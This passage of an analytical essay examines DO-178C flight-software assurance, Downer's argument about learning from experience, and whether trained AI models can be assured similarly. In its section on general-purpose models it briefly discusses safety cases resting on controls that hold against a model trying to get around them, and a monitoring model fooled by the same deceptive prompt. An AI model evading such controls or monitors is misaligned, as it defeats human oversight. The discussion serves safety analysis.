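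At Level D, the main argument is first that the software's high-level requirements properly express what the system needs from it, and second that the finished program meets those requirements. Holloway and Graydon treat the checks on detailed design and source code, which begin at Level C, as grounds for greater confidence in these two steps rather than as an additional step.

The argument relies on a separate safety process and on sound system requirements, as the spoiler example showed. It also relies on the documents used as evidence being complete, consistent and unambiguous. DO-178C has objectives for checking consistency and ambiguity, but none that directly requires developers to show that the software requirements are complete. Completeness is important because most known serious flight software failures involved requirements that missed or mishandled some situation.

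Holloway and Graydon often found no reason for a link. For example, Level D developers must show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and can be traced back to the system requirements. Neither DO-178C nor its official supporting document explains why that is enough, so Holloway and Graydon could write only that it was sufficient for Level D.

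Asking the committee that wrote DO-178C would not have filled these gaps. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but they disagreed about why, and even more about why particular objectives belonged to particular levels. Holloway and Graydon suspect this disagreement helps explain why different assessors treat applicants differently. In the survey that the National Research Council committee cited, 76% of respondents said approving authorities were inconsistent.

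The objectives may still work, because engineers can learn from experience that a practice is useful without agreeing on the reason. Holloway and Graydon found the overall argument generally adequate in the abstract, but they thought only the details of a particular project could show whether it succeeded there. The missing reasons make the standard risky to change, however. Daniels warns that a company trying to save money could drop something essential without realising it.

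### Can anyone judge the parts separately?

A defender of DO-178C could reply that its parts work together, so researchers who study one part alone will underestimate the effect of the whole standard. For example, either the trace table or the coverage measurement could reveal the forgotten spoiler shortcut, `workshop_raise`, so removing only one of these checks in a study would appear harmless. If a company removed both, the shortcut could end up in the aircraft.

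Hoare suggests another way tests can help without finding faults. He thinks the real value of a test is that it exposes weaknesses in how people produce code. There was some evidence that planning demanding tests early made a product more reliable even when the developers ran out of time to run them. If Level A programmers write more carefully because they know their code will be tested for MC/DC, that could explain why survey respondents said the tests rarely reveal errors.

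This is a reasonable answer to anyone who would abolish MC/DC because of that survey. But the same argument could defend any requirement, even if its tests find no faults, by crediting it with encouraging careful work. It is less convincing against a comparison of whole levels, such as the one Daniels proposed, because each level is a package of checks that are meant to work together. Comparing Level D with Level C would probably be the most informative, because that step adds the most objectives.

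## Has flight software done without learning from experience?

Experience may be filling some of the gaps in the reasoning behind DO-178C. The sociologist John Downer goes further, arguing that analysis and testing could never have made airliners as reliable as they are, and that the industry owes its record to decades of flying, investigating failures and changing its designs very little. If that holds for software, then software's record is partly due to experience rather than development assurance.

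### Downer's argument

An army can measure a rifle's reliability by counting how often it has jammed, but aviation regulators have to predict a new airliner's reliability because they approve it before it has a service record. Tests can't run long enough to show that the airliner meets the required failure rate, so engineers test individual parts to a lower standard and multiply the parts' failure probabilities together.

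Downer finds weaknesses in both the multiplication and the tests. The multiplication has the same flaw for hardware as for separately written programs, because parts can fail together. Birds fly in flocks, so an aircraft that takes a bird into one engine is more likely to take one into the other, and an engine that explodes can endanger the whole aircraft. The tests also don't fully reproduce real flying conditions. To test whether an engine can survive a bird strike, testers run it at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but engineers still disagree about the right species, number and speed. Such differences hardly matter if an engine is allowed to fail once in 10,000 hours, but they can make a prediction of one failure in a billion hours unreliable.

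Designers have the same problem. To build something that almost never fails, they have to foresee nearly every way it could fail, and they rely on the same imperfect tests and models to do so. We would therefore expect new airliners to be unpredictable and fairly unreliable. Yet airlines have flown thousands of nearly identical aircraft for decades, and the records mostly match what regulators predicted. Downer calls this the aviation paradox.

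Downer's solution is that regulators predict a new aircraft's reliability from the record of earlier ones, not really from tests. They satisfy themselves that the changes won't make things worse, and expect the new aircraft to do about as well. An earlier aircraft's record is a guide only if the new one is much like it. The industry keeps them alike through design stability, its reluctance to adopt new designs, materials or principles until someone has tried them thoroughly elsewhere.

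Engineers also have to study failures to improve reliability. Many of the conditions that their tests miss are so rare that they appear only after an enormous number of flights. The lessons tend to be very specific, such as how metal cracks around a certain arrangement of rivets, so a manufacturer loses their benefit if it changes its designs too much.

### Concorde and the 737

Downer's test case is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that flew passengers from 1976 to 2003. Its speed required an unusual wing, heat-resistant alloys, a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway, and a higher cruising altitude than other airliners. Only 14 entered service. One crashed near Paris in July 2000. Downer counts about 50,000 Concorde flights in total, or 20 crashes per million flights. Airliners of that period had very roughly one fatal accident per million.

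Downer compares Concorde's 50,000 flights with 232 million by the Boeing 737 over the same years. The 737 figure looks too high, because it would mean an average of more than 23,000 flights a day for 27 years, and Boeing didn't deliver its 5,000th 737 until 2006. But the 737 undoubtedly flew far more often than Concorde, and the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

A bigger weakness is that Concorde had only one crash. If it had been as safe as an airliner with one fatal accident per million flights, it would still have had about a 5% chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out, especially since Downer chose Concorde knowing that it had crashed.

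The Concorde crash supports Downer's point about studying failures at least as well as his point about design stability. A tyre ran over a strip of metal and burst, and the debris led to a ruptured fuel tank and a fire. Burst tyres had punctured Concorde's tanks before, including at Washington in 1979. Concorde's novelty may have made it vulnerable, but there had been warnings even in its short service history, and the changes made in response were not enough to prevent the crash.

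### Where fly-by-wire came from

Downer cites fly-by-wire as an example of design stability, because manufacturers waited to adopt it until military aircraft had used it "for decades". The history only partly supports this. In 1972 NASA flew an F-8 fighter controlled through a digital computer from the Apollo programme, with no mechanical link between the pilot and the control surfaces. The F-16 fighter entered service in the late 1970s with analogue fly-by-wire, which uses electronic circuits without software. The F/A-18, a fighter with digital fly-by-wire, entered service in 1983, only five years before the A320 airliner.

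Some airliners had electrical flight controls before the A320. Concorde, which Downer uses to show the danger of novelty, was a forerunner, with analogue electrical controls and a mechanical backup. The Airbus A310, which entered service in 1983, used digital computers for its spoilers, flaps and slats. This was a fairly low-risk way to start using them, because an A310 could land safely if those computers simply stopped working.

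Designers of civil aircraft could also learn from military crashes. A prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter crashed in 1989, and a prototype of the American F-22 in 1992. In both cases, the pilot's corrections and the flight control system's responses fell out of step, and the aircraft swung more and more violently. Both pilots survived. The crashes came too late to help the designers of the A320, but designers of later aircraft learned from them about a danger that airliners share.

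Airbus could learn mostly about architecture from earlier aircraft, including how many computers to install and how they should check one another. Most of the A320's code was new and had no service record. On Downer's account, such a novel system should have been less reliable than an established one.

Early in the A320's service, between June 1988 and September 1993, four crashes at Habsheim, Bangalore, Strasbourg and Warsaw killed 184 people. The investigations centred on the crews, and none found that the flight control software had violated its requirements. But the crews were using unfamiliar automation. Near Strasbourg, the pilots probably meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. Airbus later changed the display so that the two settings looked different. The A320's novelty may well have caused some of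 these deaths, through a poor fit between crews and software.

### Code and beliefs about the world

The A320's early record suggests that Downer's argument applies to requirements much more than to code. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) introduced the term "epistemic accident" for an accident caused by an engineering belief that was reasonable and well supported, but false. Its example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage over Hawaii in April 1988, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had divided the skin into ten-inch panels with straps between them. If the skin tore, the straps were supposed to turn the crack aside so that one panel flapped open and let the air out safely. But salt water had corroded the skin and fatigue cracks had formed around the rivets, and the straps did not stop the tear.

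A software requirement can contain the same sort of mistake. Airbus's engineers had good reasons for the rule that failed on Qantas flight 72, but they had not foreseen the pattern of bad data that occurred on that flight. Checking the code against the requirement could not have revealed the problem.

Engineers can check code against its requirements without knowing how birds or salt water affect an aircraft, because both the code and the requirements are written down. They may still miss errors, but for some properties they can prove that the code meets the requirement for every possible input, which nobody can do for a fuselage. Downer's reasons for distrusting tests are therefore weaker for checking code than for testing metal, although they apply fully to deciding what the code should do.

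### Old programs and small changes

New flight software is often derived from older flight software. According to Ostrower, the 737's flight management system descends from equipment that Lear Siegler, later absorbed into GE, developed for the original 737-200. The system's latest software is only the fourth major update since 1997, so the design appears stable.

But a small change to code can alter its behaviour more abruptly than a small change to a structure usually does. If a manufacturer makes a metal panel 1% thicker, its strength will usually change by a similarly small amount. Suppose a programmer changes the "or" between "loaded" and "turning" in the spoiler code to "and". On a dry runway, the spoilers will still rise on every normal landing, perhaps a moment later. On a flooded runway, if the wheels slide while both legs are loaded, the spoilers will stay down, and thousands of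 ordinary landings might not reveal the mistake.

Even unchanged code can fail in new surroundings. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch, with nobody on board. It carried navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4. But the new rocket built up sideways speed much faster, so the software tried to store a number too large for the space available.

DO-178C reflects this problem. It lets an applicant offer a program's service history as evidence, but the applicant has to show that changes to the program were controlled, that users reliably reported its problems, that it flew for long enough, and that the new aircraft will use it in a similar way. Service history can replace some of the usual evidence, but it isn't the normal route to approval. Downer could reply that the official rules misdescribe how regulators decide, but regulators do require companies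 to repeat checks after a software change. The A320 recall of 2025 shows why a long record for the previous version isn't enough.

Similarity to an earlier design can also mislead. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, points out that regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a "light modification", but can never define that term perfectly. The 737 MAX was a modification of an aircraft from the 1960s, and Boeing added software that pushed the nose down, partly to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. This software could take the aircraft out of the pilots' control, yet Boeing treated it as a minor part of a familiar design. Downer considers the resulting crashes avoidable, unlike epistemic accidents. The crashes suggest that keeping designs stable protects passengers only if engineers can recognise which changes are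 important.

### What projects taught the authors of DO-178

Much of the experience behind DO-178 came from trying to get software approved. In the 1970s companies began to put small computers into aircraft equipment, and regulators had no settled way to judge the programs. RTCA, a US body that brings companies and regulators together to write aviation standards, formed a committee in 1980 and published the first DO-178 in 1982. The standard tied the amount of checking to the harm a failure could do, but it was so general that each project had to work out what counted as compliance.

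RTCA published a more detailed edition, DO-178A, in 1985, after the first projects had shown where more guidance was needed. But companies and regulators interpreted the added detail differently, and some treated the diagrams as though they required one fixed order of work. In 1989 the FAA asked for another revision, citing these disagreements and rapid changes in software technology.

The result was DO-178B, in 1992. It replaced the three levels of DO-178A with five and set objectives for each, leaving developers freer to choose their methods. Its users raised enough questions that RTCA published a book of clarifications in 2001. DO-178C, in 2011, incorporated many of the answers, added objectives for data files that control how a program behaves, and came with the supplements for newer techniques.

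The main complaints behind these revisions were that people could not agree on what the text meant, or that it no longer fit the way they worked. RTCA did not cite an airliner crash as a reason for any of them, though committee members surely knew of accidents and incidents, which may have influenced particular objectives. This kind of experience can make a standard clearer and easier to apply, but it doesn't show whether the standard makes software fail less often. RTCA's committees had no published failure rates by software level to check this.

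### Problem reports and orders to airlines

Inside a company, engineers learn mostly from problem reports. When a reviewer, tester or customer finds something wrong, someone records it, works out its cause and effects, and decides what to do. The company may correct the code, change a requirement or a test, or look for the same mistake elsewhere. Most of this learning happens before the software flies, and outsiders rarely see it.

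Regulators don't insist that a company fix everything before approval. The FAA's AC 20-189, which has a counterpart in Europe, covers open problem reports, meaning those that the company has not closed by the time it seeks approval. The company has to classify them by their consequences. Suppose three remain open for the spoiler software:

- On some landings, the spoilers rise two seconds late. This could contribute to a major failure condition or worse, so the report is "significant". The company has to fix the problem, or show why the aircraft is acceptable without a fix.
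- A maintenance screen shows the wrong date for the last spoiler test. The fault affects a function but not safety, so the report is "functional".
- A reviewer forgot to sign a checklist. The mistake concerns how people did the work and cannot affect what the software does.

The supplier that wrote the software may not know enough about the aircraft to judge the first report, so it has to pass the information to the aircraft's manufacturer. The manufacturer also has to consider whether several minor faults could be dangerous together.

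After approval, airlines and crews also report problems. The industry learned the value of sharing these reports partly from a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner flew into a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry.

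A regulator can also order airlines to act on a software fault before it hurts anyone. In 2015 Boeing told the FAA about a problem it had found in laboratory tests of the 787, which had been in service since 2011. A counter in each generator control unit would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, and the unit would shut down its generator. If an airline had switched on all the main units at the same time, the aircraft could lose all its alternating-current power at once, even in flight. The FAA issued an airworthiness directive that required airlines to switch the power off and on regularly until Boeing had new software ready.

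The number suggests a familiar programming mistake. A common type of counter can go no higher than 2,147,483,647, and one that adds 1 every hundredth of a second reaches that limit after 248.6 days. Engineers learned about this fault without a crash, but only after airlines were flying the aircraft.

### The 737 MAX flight management fault

A more recent fault in the 737 MAX shows how slowly this kind of learning can work. The aircraft's flight management computer can guide it through planned climbs and descents, a function called vertical navigation. If the pilots abandon a landing and then change the programmed route, software versions U14 and U14.1 can disconnect this function. Johnsson explains that the autopilot then falls back on a simpler way of controlling pitch. This gives the crew more work when it is already busy.

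The Canadian airline WestJet encountered the fault in November 2024. Ostrower reports that it first appeared "in operation", but The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet*, citing the website Simple Flying, describes a test flight. WestJet told Boeing, but according to the same article, Boeing did not inform its other customers for nearly two years. It sent airlines a bulletin in August 2026.

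The public learned of the fault on 26 September, when the Wall Street Journal reported on company documents, according to KSL's *Boeing flags 737 MAX software glitch affecting landing navigation feature, WSJ reports*. The FAA was then close to approving the MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft, but two days later it said it would wait until the problem was resolved. The Straits Times' *US aviation authority delays Boeing 737 MAX 10 certification over software issue* (2026) reported that Boeing's shares fell 6.9%, which suggests how expensive it can be for a manufacturer to disclose a fault.

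On 2 October an FAA review board decided that the fault was not a safety concern, because "pilots retain full control of the aircraft" and the cockpit displays clearly show what has happened. The FAA chose to publish an information bulletin, which airlines don't have to follow, instead of an airworthiness directive. Boeing prepared a procedure that lets pilots restore the automatic guidance (The Jakarta Post, *US regulator finds Boeing 737 MAX software bug 'not a safety concern'*, 2026) and was also working on a permanent software change (Ryan, *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*, 2026).

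The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October with the fault still present. By early December, Canada's regulator expected to approve the aircraft within weeks (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*).

Airlines were less accepting than the regulator. Four large US carriers preferred U13, the version that came with the first MAX in 2017, and called it the "lesser of the two evils". United said it was not taking new aircraft with U14, but it has ordered 167 MAX 10s, which can run only on the newer software. The airlines' preference fits Downer's account well, because U13 also has faults but crews know what they are after nearly a decade.

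The episode counts in favour of learning without accidents, because an airline found a fault that development and testing had missed, and the FAA assessed it before anyone was hurt. But for 21 months, other crews could have encountered the fault without a warning that Boeing could have given them. The FAA's reasoning also depended on pilots being able to take over. Public accounts don't establish whether Boeing's supplier broke a requirement or whether no requirement covered this situation.

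### How far "without accident learning" is true

Developers have learned from experience with flight software throughout its history, so careful development alone did not make it safe. The evidence much better supports the narrower claim that the public record contains no series of airliner crashes from which programmers learned to write code that meets its requirements. Software played a part in only a few crashes, and fixing the faults they revealed could not explain its safety record, because that method would have required many more crashes.

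The claim is false for requirements, because engineers learned from crashes about wet runways, confusing displays and the danger of trusting one sensor. The industry is still applying the lessons of the 737 MAX crashes. The MAX 10 is the first airliner the FAA has certified under all the requirements of a 2020 law passed after those crashes, which requires more thorough safety assessments and closer study of how pilots respond. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that airlines have until October 2029, eleven years after the first crash, to give existing MAX aircraft better protection against false angle-of-attack readings and a way to silence mistaken stall and overspeed warnings. The law changed how companies assess the whole aircraft but did not change DO-178C.

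The table covers what is publicly known about civil aircraft. Most of the learning probably belongs in the last row, but companies have published the least about that kind.

| Source of experience | Lessons about code | Lessons about requirements | Effect on the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | None known from airliners | Major: Strasbourg, Warsaw and the 737 MAX led to design changes | No known change to DO-178, but the MAX crashes led to new rules for assessing aircraft |
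| Incidents | Possibly some, from Malaysia Airlines 124 and the A320 recall | Major: Qantas 72 exposed an unsafe way of handling bad data | No known revision in response |
| Defects found after entry into service | Some: the 787's counter | Unclear for the 737 MAX flight management fault | Regulators have rules for judging and sharing known faults |
| Errors and difficulties during development | Probably most of what companies have learned, but largely unpublished | Reviews, models and tests reveal missing or conflicting requirements | The main known reason for revisions, along with new technology |

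## Can a trained AI model be assured in the same way?

When an incident showed that a rule in flight software was unsafe, engineers could find the rule and rewrite it. But a neural network may have no single rule to find. It turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple arithmetic, using numbers called weights. A training program sets these weights, often millions of them, by adjusting them until the network's answers match a large set of examples.

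A hypothetical runway detector for an airliner uses a camera in the nose to film the approach and a neural network to mark the four corners of the runway in each image, which helps the aircraft line up. Companies want to use neural networks for such work because they often far outperform conventional programs. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) point out in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* that engineers can model every step of a radar detection from known physics, but lighting, weather and background alter a camera image in too many ways to model.

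### Where DO-178C stops working

The high-level requirements are fairly easy to write. Developers could require the detector to place each corner within five pixels whenever the runway is less than three kilometres away and a pilot could see it. From Level C upwards, developers must also write low-level requirements. For the spoilers, these specified how often to read a sensor and how many matching readings to wait for. For the detector, they would have to specify what a runway looks like in snow, at dusk, through a dirty lens or with its paint worn off. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, argue that neither text nor engineering models can cover every case. Developers instead collect images, perhaps millions, and hope that these examples will complete the requirement.

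Traceability ends at the weights that training produces. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains that nobody can work out which weights serve which requirement, so developers cannot meet the traceability objectives for the network.

The coverage objectives have the opposite problem, because they are too easy to meet. The program that runs a network does little more than repeat these lines:

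```
sum = bias + weights * inputs;
if (sum > 0) output = sum; else output = 0;
```

A single photograph sends thousands of sums through this code, some positive and some negative, so it runs every statement and produces both outcomes of the only decision. Since that decision has one condition, one photograph is in effect enough for MC/DC too. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input covered 100% of the code. Full coverage doesn't show whether the detector can find a runway in the rain, because that depends on the weights.

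Coverage also no longer exposes unwanted functions in a trained model. The forgotten spoiler shortcut, `workshop_raise`, stood out as code that no test had run. Suppose mislabelled training images cause the detector to mark wet motorways as runways. No separate piece of code causes this error, and the weights that produce it also help to find real runways. Vidot and colleagues conclude that the usual assurance activities cannot guarantee that such behaviour is absent.

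DO-178C has objectives for data files that control how a program behaves, and developers might try treating a model's weights as one of these files. They would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the weights, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network.

That leaves a statistical link between requirement and behaviour. Developers can measure how often the detector is right on a sample of images and infer how often it will be right in service. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a trained network whose weights no longer change always gives the same answer for the same image. So non-determinism, which Zietsman blames for the loss of a firmer link, is the wrong explanation for a runway detector, though it is reasonable for chatbots that choose words partly at random. Developers are uncertain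 about which images the detector will receive and what it will do with those that nobody has tried.

### What aviation offers instead

In 2020 EASA began studying these problems with Daedalean, a company developing vision systems for aircraft, using a runway detector as a test case. According to EASA, a second joint project then developed the idea of learning assurance. Learning assurance is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and training, and that the model will perform well enough on inputs it was not trained on. EASA later managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways of showing this.

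The developer first defines the system's operational domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work. For the runway detector, this might be paved runways at least 30 metres wide, in daylight, with visibility above five kilometres and one approved type of camera. Gariel and colleagues want applicants to list every external condition the system may encounter and how often they expect each one.

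The images have to cover that domain in realistic proportions, and developers need a record of where each image came from and how it was labelled. Gariel and colleagues would keep a separate certification dataset that nobody uses for training. Its images should come from different flights than the training images, ideally collected by an independent party, because a network can score well on images that are almost identical to its training examples. The requirements also need separate limits for particular conditions, because an overall score can hide failures in rare ones. If snow appears in 1% of the images, a detector that is right 99% of the time could be wrong on every image with snow.

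In its work with Daedalean, EASA also recommended that training be repeatable and settle on a stable result. The developer then freezes the weights so the aircraft carries the same network the testers examined. Gariel and colleagues rule out learning in flight for this reason.

A runtime monitor can limit the damage from errors that remain. For the runway detector, a conventional program could compare the marked corners with the runway's surveyed position and the aircraft's satellite position, and disconnect the detector if they did not match. Like the monitor on the spoilers, it would leave the aircraft with no output instead of a wrong one. In a September paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) also asks how companies will detect falling performance and data drift after deployment. Data drift is a change in the inputs over time, such as airports replacing their runway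 lights.

The weakest part of this scheme is the claim that the images represent the domain. Developers can count the images for each type of weather and time of day, but only for conditions they thought to list. A condition they overlooked will be missing from the images, just as it would be from a simulator.

### Putting a failure rate on a network

Aviation regulators have traditionally not used failure rates to approve software, but Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, expects them to require failure rates for learned components. Pai gives the example of an emergency braking system that uses a camera and a neural network to detect no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis, and warns the crew. A missed warning is a minor failure condition because the pilots also watch for the signs. Pai divides the permitted failure rate among the system's parts, assumes two signs on an average flight, and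 calculates that the network may miss at most about two signs in 10,000.

The network examines 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of them. Suppose six are enough and the network misses the sign in 10% of images, independently each time. The chance of missing it in seven or more of the 12 is then about 5 in 100,000, well within the limit. If the network missed the sign in 15% of images, the chance would be about 7 in 10,000, which is too high.

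But 12 images of one sign, taken within a few seconds, are not independent. The network can fail on all of them together, just as separately written programs can fail together. If the sun is low enough on one approach in 1,000 for the network to miss the sign in every image, the system will miss at least ten signs in 10,000. That is five times the limit, although the network's average score will hardly change.

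Testing is at least practical at this level. To be 95% confident of meeting a limit of two in 10,000, a company needs about 15,000 independent encounters without a missed sign, which it could plausibly collect. For a catastrophic failure condition, the same arithmetic requires three billion failure-free hours. Statistical evidence can therefore support a network whose failure would be minor, and perhaps one whose failure would be major, but it cannot by itself support one whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

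### The rules in December 2026

The first aviation standard for machine learning will have a similar ceiling. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body, are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, limits the first edition to Level C and below, and to models that are trained on labelled examples and do not adapt in service. An SAE ballot on an earlier draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee had hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A later edition is meant to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

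EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the rules respond to the EU's AI Act and should maintain the current level of safety. They set general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics, and apply to systems that assist people or cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them as of September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also consulted on draft guidance for reinforcement learning and for advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent.

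The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first issued in 2024, is a plan and contains no new rules. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing, and proposes gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. The roadmap acknowledges that the industry had no method for assuring the safety of AI, so designers had to develop their own methods and coordinate them with the FAA. It mentions one existing use of machine learning, in the design of ACAS X, the latest family of collision avoidance systems. Engineers designed the logic of earlier systems around particular scenarios, while ACAS X uses risk models developed through machine learning.

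The US research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) still recommends new standards and certification processes for AI, although its research ended in 2024.

### Level D and ACAS Xu

For the least critical functions, companies may be able to use DO-178C as it stands. Dmitriev and colleagues propose treating training as part of system design, which comes before software development. The software team then receives the trained network as a finished design, which takes the place of the low-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or code coverage, so Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a frozen network can meet all the remaining objectives.

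That could be useful for a system such as one that points out runway debris to the crew. But the result depends on how little Level D requires. The network would be just as hard to understand as one at Level A, though its developers would not have to show that they understood it.

Formal verification has gone further, because it can establish facts about the network itself. Researchers trained small networks to approximate the logic of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to prove certain properties of these networks, for example that every input in some region leads to the same advice.

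It helped that the networks receive only a few numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance, direction and speed. Engineers can use those numbers to state exactly what they want, for instance that the system must not order a turn when the other aircraft is slow and far away. The networks also had only about 300 neurons each, where a neuron is one of the small sums in the code above. Levy and Perl put the practical limit for exact proofs of this kind at a few thousand neurons. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case.

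Other methods can handle larger networks, but Gariel and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to express "performs well in any weather" in a form that a proof can use, and more computing power would not solve that problem. One team fully verified a vision network, but needed a complete model of the scene and of how the camera formed the image, which Gariel and colleagues consider impractical for an aircraft in the open sky. Even the ACAS Xu proofs do not establish that following the network's advice will prevent a collision.

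### Proposals for general-purpose models

Users choose what tasks to give a general-purpose model, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, so its developers can't list its operating conditions as they could for a runway detector, which does only one task.

One proposal is to borrow the safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments an AI company could make: that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well despite being capable of harm, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. To argue that the model is incapable, the company would have to show that its evaluators would have found a dangerous capability if there were one. To rely on controls, it would have to show that they work even against a model that tries to get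 around them.

The main objection is that such arguments depend on knowing how people will use the system. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot, which must limit its force around frail people in a care home, while in a factory the most important precaution may be a way to disable it before maintenance. Carmakers have a procedure for assessing a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of the three researchers advised on such an assessment of an electric motor and found it harder than assessing an actual design, because the analysis had to cover every possible arrangement of motors. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

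McDermid and colleagues also examine an early Google DeepMind framework, which proposed a safety case for keeping incidents below a set number. For the most severe harms, any number above zero seems too high. They suggest counting an incident whenever a safeguard has to act, so that an incident would hurt someone only if several safeguards failed. This would help only if the safeguards did not share a weakness. If a company used a second copy of its model to screen the first one's answers, the same deceptive prompt might fool both.

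Robin Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, propose relying on the model as little as possible. They argue that depending on a critical component requires understanding its behaviour almost completely, which they consider infeasible for learned models. They would surround the model with simpler components that guard against its mistakes. A developer would have to show that these guards keep the whole system safe whatever the model does, as the satellite check might for the runway detector. But they acknowledge that guards often need machine learning too. A guard for a self-driving car has to detect pedestrians, and one for a chatbot would have to recognise dangerous chemistry advice in any wording or language.

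Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" aim for proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the model. Developers might avoid the problem of scale by proving something about a program or plan that the AI produces, rather than about the network itself. But a proof can't make up for a mistake in the specification or the world model. Even with a valid proof that the spoiler software obeyed H1, the panels would still have stayed down on the wet runway. Proving that a chatbot won't help someone build a weapon would require a world model that predicts what people do with information.

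Levy and Perl's proposed statistical certificate relies on measurement. A regulator sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. Testers take sample inputs, alter each one at random within that range, and record the network's confidence in its most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the testers can calculate how often a score would be high enough to cause a mistake, even if no mistake occurred in the test. They don't need to see the network's weights. On the ACAS Xu networks, these estimates differed from the exact answers by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact method.

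That accuracy is far from enough for Levy and Perl's example, an automatic braking system for cars with a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. On a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a few thousand samples cannot show whether the distribution still follows the curve that far out. The method also averages its results over many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in the average, which requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs for 99% confidence and a margin of 10⁻⁹.

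The formal guarantee often does not hold for language models, because their scores may not follow a bell curve when testers add random typing errors to a prompt. The estimates have still been accurate in trials. The certificate also does not cover deliberate attacks, which are a large part of the danger from a model that anyone can prompt.

### Which obstacle is deepest?

Assurance of a trained model can fail because nobody can write the specification, nobody can check the model against it, or nobody knows how people will use the model. One way to compare these obstacles is to imagine removing each in turn.

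Better checking helps most where the specification is already easy to write. If a program could check any network, however large, against any precise statement, researchers could immediately extend the ACAS Xu proofs to much bigger networks. But the developers of the runway detector would still have nothing to check their network against, because they have no precise statement of what a runway looks like.

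If those developers knew every kind of scene the detector would encounter, and how often, they could collect images of each, have people mark the runway's corners, and test the network on them. People can recognise a runway without being able to define one, so labelled examples can largely replace a specification. The main obstacle for the detector is therefore knowing the range of conditions it will be used in. Airlines can narrow that range by using the system only at certain airports and in certain weather.

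The same knowledge would help much less with a general-purpose model. Even with a complete list of the requests it would receive, reviewers would have to decide which answers were acceptable. They would disagree about some answers, and they might not be able to tell whether others, such as a long program or an unfamiliar laboratory procedure, were safe.

The deepest obstacle to assuring a general-purpose model is specifying which outputs are harmful. Wrong requirements also caused most of the known serious failures of flight software. If somebody could write a test that recognised every harmful output, developers could run it on each answer and block the ones that failed, without proving anything about the model or predicting what users would ask. The spoiler monitor enforces its one rule in the same way. Developers can already write parts of the specification. For example, a conventional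 program can stop a coding agent from sending data outside the company's network. A rule against harm that depends on what somebody later does with an answer is much harder to write.

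## What does flight software do to the argument for iterative AI safety?

Supporters of iterative AI safety can answer that nobody needs a complete specification of harm if experience will reveal the harms one at a time. Decker and LeCun both cite aviation as evidence that this works. They put the argument differently, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Aviation is very safe.
2. It became safe because people built aircraft, saw how they failed and fixed the faults.
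3. AI is like aviation in the ways that matter to this method.
4. So the same method will make AI safe.

Even people who expect AI to end in disaster accept aviation's safety record. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the US rate over the past two decades at about one fatal accident per 20 million flight hours.

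Flight software is a problem for the second step of the argument. A fly-by-wire airliner depends on its software as much as on its wings, but programmers did not learn to write that software from a series of crashes. They could not have, because removing rare faults one crash at a time would have taken decades and perhaps thousands of deaths.

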